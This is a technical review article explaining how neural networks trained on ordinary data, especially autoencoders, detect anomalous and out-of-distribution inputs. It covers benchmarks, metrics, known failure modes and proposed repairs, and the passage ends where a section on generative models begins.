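# Generic normality feature learning: how networks trained on ordinary tasks detect anomalous and out-of-distribution inputs

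## Learning what is normal in order to notice what is not

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that differ from what is ordinary in a dataset, such as a fraudulent payment, a tumour on a tissue slide or a cracked part on a production line. In one approach, generic normality feature learning, an engineer trains a neural network on ordinary data with a task that is not designed to detect anomalies, such as compressing each input and rebuilding it. The engineer then scores new inputs by how badly they fit what the network has learned. The name comes from *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, a review of the field by Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020).

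A detector that inspects photographs of screws as they leave a machine may have to learn what a screw should look like from sound ones alone. *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021) presents a widely used test of this task, with photographs of ten kinds of object and five kinds of surface. The screw category has 320 training photographs, all of sound screws, and its test photographs show 41 more sound screws and 119 damaged ones, with five kinds of damage. Across all fifteen categories, the 3,629 training images contain no defects, and the test images contain 73 kinds of defect.

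Training an ordinary two-class classifier to detect broken screws requires pictures of broken screws. These are scarce because manufacturers tune their processes to produce as few defects as possible, and nobody knows beforehand which kinds of defect will occur. The problem is worse in other fields. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that labelling may require a pathologist or an aerospace engineer, and that producing anomalies on purpose is mostly impractical when it would mean wrecking a machine.

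Having a few example defects would not solve the problem either, because anomalies have little in common with one another. Pang and colleagues note that a robbery, a burglary and a traffic accident look nothing alike on surveillance video. A classifier trained on five kinds of screw damage learns to distinguish sound screws from those five, but that training gives no reason to expect it to catch a sixth. Known anomalies help when they are available, but the usual strategy is to model ordinary inputs, which are plentiful, and treat departures from the model as suspect.

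### Anomalies, novelties and shifted distributions

"Normal" here means ordinary. It has no connection with the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution of statistics. Ruff and colleagues make the idea precise by supposing that some probability distribution P⁺ governs ordinary behaviour in an application. Its density p⁺(x) is high where ordinary inputs crowd together and low where they seldom occur. The anomalies are then the inputs whose density falls at or below some small threshold τ:

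$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

The definition is only useful if ordinary inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. This is very plausible for photographs, because almost every way of filling a million pixels with grey values looks like static, and images of undamaged screws are a tiny fraction of the rest. The assumption does not require anomalies to cluster.

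Low density does not quite match what a user wants to find, though. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a distribution of cats. A dog is an anomaly in the strict sense because it comes from a different source. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a cat. A new breed of cat is a novelty, and the model of normality should expand to include it. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because the same methods find all three. That is fair when discussing methods, but for a user, an anomaly is an input that differs from the normal data in a way the user cares about, and a rare cat may be of no interest.

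Researchers distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection in different ways. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mainly separate the two by how they regard an unusual input. Anomaly detection treats it as an error or a fraud, while novelty detection keeps it as something to learn from. Bergmann and colleagues reserve "novelty detection" for whole images that differ greatly from the training data, and "anomaly detection" for subtle deviations in small regions.

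People who build classifiers use different terms for much the same problem. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the reference data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Yang and colleagues describe a food classifier that receives a selfie. It should reject the image, but without some form of OOD detection it will assign the selfie to one of its food classes. An OOD detector usually works alongside a classifier that must still sort ID inputs into their classes, whereas an anomaly detector treats all normal data as a single class.

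Inputs can shift in what they show or in how they look. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, so the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes, and the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes with it. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the labels stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system shown a bicycle when it has no category for bicycles, and covariate shift with a system shown familiar categories at night. Most work on OOD detection is about semantic shift, since a good classifier is supposed to handle changes in style. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a cautious model should reject any input unlike its training data.

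The distinction between semantic and covariate shift does not fit industrial inspection well. Yang and colleagues classify inspection under covariate shift, because a scratched screw is still a screw. But an undamaged screw photographed under a different lamp is also still a screw, and the detector should not flag it. Training photographs taken under one lamp don't show which of these two changes matters.

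A newer benchmark, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025), tests this with more than 8,000 images in eight inspection scenarios. The training and validation images show only defect-free parts, while the test images show both sound and defective parts under lighting that may not appear in the training images. Transparent objects and extremely small defects add to the difficulty. The best methods of 2025 averaged below 60% in AU-PRO, a measure of how well a method outlines the defective regions. On the older MVTec dataset, leading methods were often less than one percentage point apart.

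OOD inputs vary in how hard they are to spot. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the reference data, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, is near-OOD when CIFAR-10 is the reference. The CIFAR-10 photographs are far-OOD when the reference is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

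Papers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark collection, defines near-OOD sets as differing from the reference data only by semantic shift, and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) separates the two by similarity of meaning. For ImageNet, a very large and varied photograph collection, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts a split based on how difficult each dataset is for detectors. Because that split defines near-OOD as the harder group, detectors' worse performance on it is not an independent finding.

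Some OOD inputs are closer to the training data than any of these. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) introduces "adjacent" OOD data, such as the same face with an expression missing from the training set, and argues that the usual near-OOD tests give too little assurance when ID and OOD inputs overlap so heavily.

The state of the training data matters as well. In the cleaner setting every training input is normal, as with the MVTec screws. In the other setting the data are unlabelled and may hide anomalies. Ruff and colleagues write the second case as a mixture,

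$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^+ + \eta\,P^-$$

where P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies and η is the contamination rate. With η = 0.02, a thousand photographs contain about twenty defective parts, and nobody knows which twenty. This can happen without any carelessness, for example when a machine has already begun to wear while engineers collect its "healthy" data. The higher the contamination, the further the region that the detector treats as normal stretches to take in the anomalies.

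Researchers use inconsistent names for these settings. Pang and colleagues call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised", while other researchers call it "unsupervised". Ruff and colleagues find the first usage confusing and keep "semi-supervised" for unlabelled data with a few labelled examples. They also doubt that the clean setting is common, because people have rarely confirmed that every training input is normal.

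### The general scheme

Pang and colleagues describe generic normality feature learning in two lines. The first is the training:

$$\{\Theta^*, W^*\} = \arg\min_{\Theta,\, W} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell\big(\psi(\phi(x;\Theta);W)\big)$$

The second is the scoring:

$$s_x = f(x, \phi_{\Theta^*}, \psi_{W^*})$$

The first line is easiest to read from the inside out. Let x be one screw photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 grey pixels, about a million numbers. The encoder φ, a network with adjustable weights Θ, turns the photograph into a much shorter vector, perhaps a few hundred numbers. That vector is the representation, and its entries are the features. The surrogate task ψ, which has its own weights W, does some job using only the features, in the simplest case rebuilding the photograph. The loss ℓ measures how badly the job went, for instance by adding up the squared differences between the original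 and rebuilt pixels. Training adjusts Θ and W together until the total loss over the dataset 𝒳 is as low as the optimiser can make it, and the stars mark the weights at that point.

The scoring rule f is used only after training. It runs a new input through the trained parts and returns an anomaly score, which is higher for less normal inputs. Neither f nor any anomaly appears in the first line, so an engineer can change the scoring rule without retraining, and two rules applied to the same network may flag different inputs as anomalous. Pang and colleagues sort the surrogate tasks into four families: rebuilding the input, generating data that resemble it, predicting the next item in a sequence, and naming the transformation applied to an image.

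They expect the representations to help with anomalies because training forces them to capture "key underlying data regularities". In the screw example, a few hundred numbers cannot record a million pixels one by one. The easiest way for the network to reach a low loss is to use those numbers for what varies between good screws, such as position and rotation, and to store what all good screws share, such as the spacing of the thread, in its weights. A flattened thread breaks one of these shared regularities. The network reconstructs the screw with an intact thread, and the mismatch with the original image raises the anomaly score.

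A low loss on normal data is evidence that the network has captured regularities of normal data, but not that it will do worse on anomalies, because training does not penalise it for rebuilding a damaged screw just as well. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the features learned by rebuilding as a generic summary of the data that is not optimised for detecting irregularities, and they state an assumption for each family of tasks, for example that normal inputs are easier than anomalies to restore from a compressed form. Such an assumption has to be tested empirically, and it may hold for screws but not for carpets.

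### Two neighbouring arrangements

Pang and colleagues order deep anomaly detectors by how closely feature learning is tied to anomaly scoring. In the least integrated methods, a network extracts features and a separate detector scores them. In the most integrated methods, a network learns to output the anomaly score itself, often with the help of a few labelled anomalies. Generic normality feature learning falls between these, as do methods that train features for one particular anomaly measure.

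When the scoring rule is most loosely connected to the network, the network only extracts features, z = φ(x; Θ), and the rule that scores z plays no part in training φ. The encoder might be a standard image classifier that someone else trained on ImageNet. The scoring rule might be a one-class support vector machine, a classical method that learns a boundary between the bulk of the data and everything else.

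Pang and colleagues can place two methods in different categories even when both use the same trained network. Suppose an engineer trains a network to reconstruct video frames. The method counts as generic normality feature learning if the engineer scores new frames by reconstruction error, but as feature extraction if the engineer passes the network's features to a one-class support vector machine.

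Many current detectors use frozen features from large pretrained models, and the 2020 taxonomy classes them as feature extraction methods. They also assume that a network trained for another purpose keeps the information that distinguishes anomalies from normal inputs. But their encoder learned its regularities from other photographs, and the undamaged screws are used only afterwards, as the reference for the scoring rule. Even so, Bergmann and colleagues found that methods with pretrained features beat everything else they tested on the original MVTec data.

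The other related approach trains the network directly on the anomaly measure. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) criticised earlier deep detectors for all training on some task other than anomaly detection, and proposed Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). It fixes a point c in feature space and trains the encoder to map normal data close to it, by minimising the average of ‖φ(x; Θ) − c‖² plus a small penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new input is the same squared distance. To bring every undamaged screw close to c, the encoder must keep the features they share and discard those that distinguish them, and the hope is that a damaged screw lands further out. Without further constraints, the encoder could reach a distance of zero by ignoring its input and mapping everything to c, which would make it useless for detection.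 Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. To prevent it, they set c before training to the average of the network's initial outputs, remove the constant (bias) terms from the layers, and avoid activation functions that level off at a non-zero value. In their experiments, they initialised the encoder from a network already trained to reconstruct the same images, so even this purpose-built method began with generic features.

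### Measuring a detector

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies score 3 and 5. The anomaly with score 5 scores higher than all three normal inputs, and the anomaly with score 3 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six anomaly-normal pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A perfect detector reaches 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all doesn't change it.

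Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD, which is trained specifically for anomaly detection, by taking each MNIST digit in turn as the normal class and the other nine as anomalies. On this scale, it averaged about 0.95 over the ten digits, against 0.90 for a network that scored images by reconstruction error. In the same test on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.65 and 0.59, and with birds as the normal class Deep SVDD scored 0.51, about what guessing would score. These are small networks from 2018, and the absolute numbers are long out of date, but the tailored objective added only five or six points, while moving from digits to photographs lowered both averages by about thirty.

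FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. The convention here treats "normal" as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, not a false alarm. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of three normal inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold must be at 4 or just above. The detector then accepts the anomaly with score 3 and rejects the one with score 5, which gives an FPR@95 of 50%. The same five scores give a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR@95 because one unusual normal input raises the threshold.

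The factory can set that threshold using only normal inputs, which it has in abundance, but it needs examples of defects to measure how many the threshold misses. Bergmann and colleagues found choosing a threshold highly challenging in practice, even with a benchmark's images to work from.

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how rare anomalies are, but the share of alarms that are genuine does. If a day's output contains 10,000 sound screws and 10 damaged ones, a detector with an FPR@95 of 10% catches nine of the damaged screws but also rejects 5% of the sound ones, or 500 screws. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is then genuine. If defects were a hundred times as common, most alarms would be genuine, yet both measures would be unchanged.

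## Reconstruction: autoencoders and their errors

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to output a copy of its input. It usually has a bottleneck, a middle layer that holds far fewer numbers than the input, which prevents the network from simply passing the input through. The network fills in the missing detail using regularities in the training data, so its copy of an anomaly should be wrong.

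*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) trains small autoencoders on the MNIST digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. In one autoencoder, the encoder reduces these to 16 numbers, and the decoder expands the 16 back to 784. The copies are imperfect but legible. They are much better with 64 numbers in the middle, while with 8 some digits turn into others, such as a 4 into a 9.

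Pang and colleagues write the training as a search for the encoder weights Θₑ and decoder weights Θ_d that give the smallest total squared error on the training data:

$$\{\Theta_e^*, \Theta_d^*\} = \arg\min_{\Theta_e,\,\Theta_d} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big\|x - \phi_d(\phi_e(x;\Theta_e);\Theta_d)\big\|^2$$

The anomaly score of a new input is the same squared error, with the weights now fixed:

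$$s_x = \big\|x - \phi_d(\phi_e(x;\Theta_e^*);\Theta_d^*)\big\|^2$$

Using this score assumes that the network rebuilds normal inputs better than anomalies, which the loss does nothing to enforce.

Michelucci gives an easy case in which the assumption holds. After training an autoencoder with a 64-number bottleneck on 60,000 digits, he adds one photograph of a shoe to the 10,000 test digits and ranks all 10,001 images by their error. The shoe has the largest error, 0.062. The next largest, 0.022, belongs to a scrawl that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. Michelucci also warns that autoencoders with different architectures may pick out different outliers, and suggests averaging the errors of several models or taking the largest.

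Autoencoders date from the 1980s. According to Pang and colleagues, the replicator neural network was the first to use reconstruction to find anomalies. It had three hidden layers and worked on tables of numbers. Its activation functions favoured a few fixed output levels, so the hidden layers sorted the data into groups, which helped it find anomalies that occur in clusters.

Later variants change what the code in the bottleneck looks like:

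- A sparse autoencoder lets only a few hidden units be active at once, for example the K most active.
- A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to output the clean original. (Masked autoencoders, which hide parts of the input, are close relatives that now often serve as feature extractors.)
- A contractive autoencoder pays a penalty when small changes to the input move the code much. The penalty is the size of the encoder's matrix of derivatives.
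- A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a spread of possible codes and keeps the codes close to a distribution that the engineer chose beforehand.

All four can give better representations. None of their losses includes a term for inputs far from the training data.

### Three points and a line

A two-dimensional example is enough to see both why the score works and how it fails. Suppose a machine has two sensors that measure the same thing, and that in normal operation both readings lie between 0 and 3 and nearly agree. Plotted against each other, the normal readings lie close to the line x = y. An autoencoder with a single number in its bottleneck does best by storing the position along that line. The decoder then places the point back on the line, so the network as a whole sends (x, y) to (m, m), where m is the average of the two readings. The squared error is

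$$(x-m)^2 + (y-m)^2 = \frac{(x-y)^2}{2}$$

For the normal reading (1.1, 0.9), the copy is (1, 1) and the error is 0.02. If one sensor breaks and the readings are (2, 0), the copy is again (1, 1), but the error is 2, a hundred times larger, so the detector can identify the anomaly here.

If the machine overheats and both sensors read 100, the point (100, 100) is still on the line, so its copy is also (100, 100) and its error is 0. The detector therefore rates it as more normal than any training point that is even slightly off the line. The score measures only how much the two readings differ. The bottleneck stores the size of the readings, which would be easy to check, but the score doesn't use it.

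### Perfect copies at any distance

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the same thing happens in any number of dimensions. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that finds the d perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. Let the columns of the matrix V_d be those directions, each of length one, so that V_dᵀV_d is the identity matrix. After subtracting the mean of the data, PCA encodes a row of numbers x as xV_d and decodes it by multiplying by V_dᵀ. Now take any d numbers c and construct the point a = cV_dᵀ. Its copy is

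$$aV_dV_d^T = cV_d^TV_dV_d^T = cV_d^T = a$$

so the error is exactly zero. Nothing in this calculation limits the size of c. The length of a equals the length of c, while the training data are a finite set of points, so for any distance δ there is an a farther than δ from all of them that PCA rebuilds without error.

A linear autoencoder, which has no activation functions, has the same problem. At its optimum, the encoder is V_dC for some invertible matrix C, and the decoder is C⁻¹V_dᵀ. C and C⁻¹ cancel, leaving V_dV_dᵀ as before. Adding constant (bias) terms to the layers only reproduces the subtraction of the mean. Bouman and Heskes credit much of the mathematics to Bourlard and Kamp's 1988 work, apply it to anomaly detection, and ask whether modern networks behave the same way.

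Most modern networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. Because the network has finitely many units, the switching stops far enough out in any direction. A ReLU autoencoder can therefore act like a linear one beyond the edge of the data. If it reconstructs the outermost training points accurately, it may do the same for inputs farther out in the same direction.

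The match between input and output is rarely perfect, which limits how far the problem extends. Suppose the sensor network returns 0.99 times its input along the diagonal. It then turns (10, 10) into (9.9, 9.9), with an error of 0.02, the same as for the normal reading, and (100, 100) into (99, 99), with an error of 2, the same as for the broken sensor. A one percent mismatch exposes the most remote points, but readings three times above the normal range still pass.

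Bouman and Heskes see this pattern in small experiments. They train a network with layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units on a hundred points from a single cluster, and find that the error is lower in an area well outside the data than in much of the cluster. Sigmoid activations prevent this because they flatten out for large inputs, so the network can't reproduce points far from the data. With two clusters, though, the sigmoid network has a band of low error between them. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, which is why most engineers stopped using them there.

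### A non-digit that beats every digit

In a test on images, Bouman and Heskes train a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a bottleneck of only two numbers, which can be plotted on a plane. At each point on the plane, they decode the two numbers into an artificial image, feed that image back through the autoencoder and record the error. Near (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the training digits, they find a region of very low error. The image there shares some strokes with the training digits but is not a digit. Its error is 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the training image that the network reconstructs best.

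That is a ratio of about 600, and it overstates the danger. The images this decoder can produce form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. Real handwriting varies in more than two ways, so real digits lie off the surface and always have some reconstruction error, while an image taken from the surface may have none. Bouman and Heskes also had to search for their example, and a scanner is unlikely to produce it by chance. Their result does prove that some images with low error are plainly not digits, and that someone who wants to evade the detector could find them.

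They repeat the search with the digits 0 and 1. Where the two classes meet, they find a blend of a 0 and a 1 with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image is 1.61. Another region of low error, past the edge of the 1s, decodes to a 1 drawn at a steep slant, which is rare in the training data but still a 1. Users sometimes want the autoencoder to go beyond its training data in this way, but the error cannot be used to distinguish a new way of writing a 1 from a shape that is not a digit.

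Bouman and Heskes report that the failure does not always appear, and that it depends on which digits count as normal and on the random seed for the initial weights. In some runs, a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. A user who has only normal data can't tell beforehand whether their network has this failure. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for anomalous images with low error before trusting a detector, using a grid when the bottleneck is tiny and gradient-based optimisation otherwise. Finding one shows that the detector has the failure, but finding none is weaker evidence that it doesn't, especially when the bottleneck is large.

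Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, provide some evidence of how much this matters for anomalies that nobody designed. They reproduce the network design in which Bouman and Heskes found their non-digit, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal classes, and test it on real digits, with the other seven classes as anomalies. Its AUROC is 0.866, which means it ranks a real anomaly above a normal digit in about 87% of pairs, so the detector still has some use, though it is unreliable.

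Reconstruction error is still used. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes it among its detectors and applies it to the states these systems encounter. The paper warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

### Why anomalies survive the bottleneck

One proposed reason why autoencoders reconstruct anomalies is an "identity shortcut", in which the network learns to copy whatever it receives. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) argues that a narrow enough bottleneck prevents this. By its argument, a code with fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it loses information that no decoder can restore, so the network can't copy every input.

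An autoencoder that can't copy every input may still copy anomalous ones. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, show an autoencoder trained on MNIST that reconstructs plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It fails to reconstruct a shirt, so it has not learned the identity function. Bouman and Heskes's network could not learn the identity function either, because its bottleneck held only two numbers, but it still reconstructed an image that was not a digit.

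The width of the bottleneck still matters. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time with ten different bottleneck widths. With the digit 2 as normal, AUROC fell from 0.90 with four numbers in the bottleneck to 0.65 with 798, about the size of the input. With the digit 1 as normal, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every width. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison on medical images, reports that a narrow bottleneck helps detect small local anomalies, but that datasets with more varied normal images need a wider one. An engineer who has no anomalies to test on cannot directly find the best width.

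Autoencoders may also reconstruct anomalies well because anomalies consist of the same parts as normal inputs. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, point to local patterns such as edges. If the network has learned to rebuild strokes, it can rebuild any figure made of strokes. Yoon and colleagues test this by training on nine of the ten digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. A plain autoencoder reaches an average AUROC of 0.68 over the ten choices. It scores 0.54, little better than guessing, when the missing digit is 9, which they observe looks much like a 4 laid over a 7.

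When 1 is the missing digit, the AUROC is 0.13, which means that in 87% of pairs the network rebuilt the unfamiliar 1 better than a digit of a kind it was trained on. Shared strokes probably don't explain a reversal that strong. A 1 is also simple, and a simple image has fewer details to get wrong. The effect is more extreme for an autoencoder trained on photographs. When Yoon and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of a single uniform grey, the AUROC was 0.006. Reconstruction error depends on both how unfamiliar an image is and how complicated it is, and for the grey images the result is almost entirely due to complexity.

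Yamaç and colleagues find the same reversal when they train on sharp photographs and try to detect blurred ones. Their VAE's reconstruction quality rises from 27.6 decibels on sharp images to 37.0 under the strongest blur, which cuts the squared error to roughly a ninth. Its AUROC averages 0.13 over seven kinds and strengths of blur. Their plain autoencoder, designed to preserve fine detail, comes close to the identity shortcut instead. It copies sharp and blurred images almost perfectly, at 63.0 and 62.7 decibels, and its AUROC for blur is 0.57.

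Yoon and colleagues train an autoencoder on eight separate clusters of points in a plane and find low error in the gaps between the clusters as well as inside them. Bouman and Heskes also find low error in regions outside the data. In the most direct reply to Bouman and Heskes so far, Yamaç and colleagues accept both findings and treat them as one problem: the set of inputs that the network can rebuild is larger than the set of normal inputs.

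Two crossing lines illustrate the argument of Yamaç and colleagues. Suppose that normal points lie on either the horizontal or the vertical axis of a plane. A linear network that rebuilds both axes must also rebuild every sum of points on them, and these sums fill the plane, so the anomaly (1, 1) has zero error. They call this "join blindness". If the bottleneck holds only one number, a linear network can rebuild only a single line, so it rebuilds some normal points badly. The ideal network rebuilds only the two axes, which requires it to be nonlinear. Its training must also penalise rebuilding the rest of the plane, because ordinary reconstruction loss is computed only on normal points.

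On this view, the bottleneck can be too narrow as well as too wide. When Yamaç and colleagues widen the bottleneck of the network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from two values to nine, the AUROC rises from 0.866 to 0.893. The wider network reconstructs an 8 with a large error, but it reconstructs a 1 quite well, as though the 1 were made from parts of a 4 or a 7.

### Repairs

Gong and colleagues try to stop the decoder from receiving unfamiliar codes. Their memory-augmented autoencoder, MemAE, holds a list of N vectors m₁ to m_N that it learns during training. For each input it compares the code z with every stored vector, turns the similarities into weights wᵢ that sum to one, sets the small weights to zero and rescales the others. The decoder never receives z itself, only the mixture

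$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i$$

After training on the digit 5, MemAE reconstructs a 9 as a 5 of similar shape, so the error is large. The decoder receives a weighted mixture of stored vectors. Because the weights are never negative and sum to one, the mixture always lies among those vectors, and the decoder never receives a code as remote as that of (100, 100). A mixture of many vectors could still reproduce an anomaly that lies between normal inputs, so MemAE drops the small weights.

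The memory improves detection modestly. With one class as normal and the others as anomalies, average AUROC rises from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10. On surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, it rises from 0.917 to 0.941. Processing a frame takes about 0.026 seconds with or without the memory. The main drawback is poorer reconstruction of normal inputs. Yoon and colleagues note that a limited number of stored memories can also produce large errors on normal but unfamiliar inputs. Bouman and Heskes describe a severe loss of reconstruction ability and substantial extra complexity in training.

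Denouden and colleagues leave the network alone and change the score. In the sensor example the code of (100, 100) is far from every code in the training data, so they measure that distance and add it to the error:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \alpha\, D_M(\phi_e(x)) + \beta\, \ell(x)$$

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error and D_M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input's code is from the average training code, relative to how much the training codes vary in each direction. The constants α and β put the two on a common scale, and setting them requires only normal data.

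In tests with one MNIST digit as normal, the combined score improved AUROC for eight of the ten digits. FPR@95 fell from 72% to 41% with 3 as the normal digit and from 51% to 26% with 9, but rose from 27% to 66% with 5. Adding the distance also makes the bottleneck width matter less. With 0 as normal, the AUROC for reconstruction error alone dropped to 0.85 at a width of 128, while the AUROC for the combined score stayed at 0.97.

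This repair requires almost no extra computation, but it assumes that normal codes cluster around a single average. If the normal data have several classes, the average may fall in a gap between them, and an anomaly in that gap would be close to the average. The blend of a 0 and a 1 that Bouman and Heskes found lay where the codes of those two classes meet, and they conclude that relying on distance in the bottleneck does not always work.

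Yoon and colleagues go further and change the training. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error ℓ(x) as defining a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell(x)}{T}\right), \qquad \Omega = \int \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell(x)}{T}\right)dx$$

A low error means a high density, T is a constant that sets the scale, and Ω makes the total probability equal to one. A network is now penalized for low error in regions away from the data, because those regions take probability away from the data. The sensor network from the earlier example cannot define a valid density, because its error is zero along an endless line, which makes Ω infinite.

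In practice, each training step lowers the error on real data and raises it on artificial inputs that the model currently rates as likely. If a non-digit has a low error, sampling should eventually produce it, and the next update raises its error. The table gives AUROC for Yoon and colleagues' plain and normalised autoencoders, which have the same architecture. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

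| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine MNIST digits | Digit 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| Nine MNIST digits | Digit 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| Nine MNIST digits | Average over ten held-out digits | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These are by far the largest improvements of the three repairs, and they cover simple images as well as shared strokes. But the training is delicate and takes a lot of computation, because every step needs new artificial inputs, generated by a random walk towards regions of low error. The starting point of the walk matters a great deal. Yoon and colleagues start it from images that the decoder can produce. When they used an older shortcut that starts from the training data, the average over the held-out digits was 0.679, no better than a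 plain autoencoder. They also had to pretrain the network as an ordinary autoencoder to get decent results on images, and they tuned its settings on a separate set of outliers. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) continues this line of work. It states that the error should rise as the density of the training data falls, and that making the error small on the training data is not enough.

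Yamaç and colleagues avoid the random walk by making their own near-anomalies. They disturb a normal input s to get s̃, and train the network so that its output ŝ is close to the clean original and far from the disturbed version:

$$\mathcal{L} = d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\{0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\}$$

When α is zero, the second term disappears and the method reduces to a denoising autoencoder. A second autoencoder can also be trained in the same way on the codes of the first, which is kept frozen, to detect anomalies that the first misses, such as the digit 1.

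On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the new loss alone raises the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Adding the nested autoencoder raises it to 0.909, and masking and sparsity raise it to 0.929. The gains are much larger on degraded photographs. Over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images, the average rises from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder to 0.929 with the new loss and 0.941 with nesting.

The photograph model was trained on disturbances that included artificial blur and noise but no rain or water, so some of this gain carries over to new kinds of damage. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such damage, because it holds only near the disturbances sampled in training. On the standard one-class benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set that included anomalies to choose which version of each trained network to keep, which a factory with only sound screws could not do.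 Even with that help, the average on CIFAR-10 was 0.717, against 0.696 for the best earlier method in their comparison.

Their theory also predicts that when a network pulls anomalies towards the normal data, which increases their reconstruction errors, it makes their codes look more normal. In all 16 MNIST configurations trained with the new loss, the anomalous codes moved closer to the normal ones. Training that makes a network's reconstruction error better for detecting anomalies can therefore make its codes worse for that purpose.

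For tables of numbers, Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, build a limit into the bottleneck itself. In their network, DiffInt, each bottleneck unit stands for a box that gives a range for every feature, such as a temperature between 10 and 30 and a pressure between 1 and 2. The code records how well the input fits each box compared with the others. An input that lies beyond all the boxes in every feature that matters gets nearly the same code as any other such input, and hence nearly the same copy, x₀. The average error per feature then has a lower bound:

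$$\text{error}(x) \ge \frac{1}{d}\|x - x_0\|_1 - \text{slack}$$

where d is the number of features and the slack shrinks as the edges of the boxes become sharper. The error must grow with distance, which is exactly what a linear autoencoder can't promise.

The conditions are strict. A typical anomaly is unusual in only a few features, and for such an input Diop and Plantevit prove only that the boxes it violates lose influence. The bound also requires a decoder whose output can't change too fast, but their main accuracy results come from a decoder without that restriction. Before scoring, they clip test values to the range of the training data, which would turn the overheated machine's (100, 100) into the highest normal reading. They argue that clipping is unlikely to hide anomalies and report no case where it did.

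DiffInt had the best average rank among 23 methods on 48 tabular datasets from the ADBench benchmark, but six other methods were statistically tied with it. DiffInt trained only on normal data, while most of its competitors trained on data that contained anomalies.

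## Generative models: likelihood, GANs and diffusion

A generative model learns to produce data that resemble its training data. If it is trained only on photographs of undamaged screws, it should be unable to produce an image of a damaged one, and it should assign such an image a low probability. A detector based on a generative adversarial network (GAN) measures how closely the model can imitate an input. Other generative models also compute a probability density for each input. For images, they can assign higher densities to anomalies than to normal inputs, even though density seems a more direct way to find anomalies.

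### Searching for the closest normal image

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training looks for

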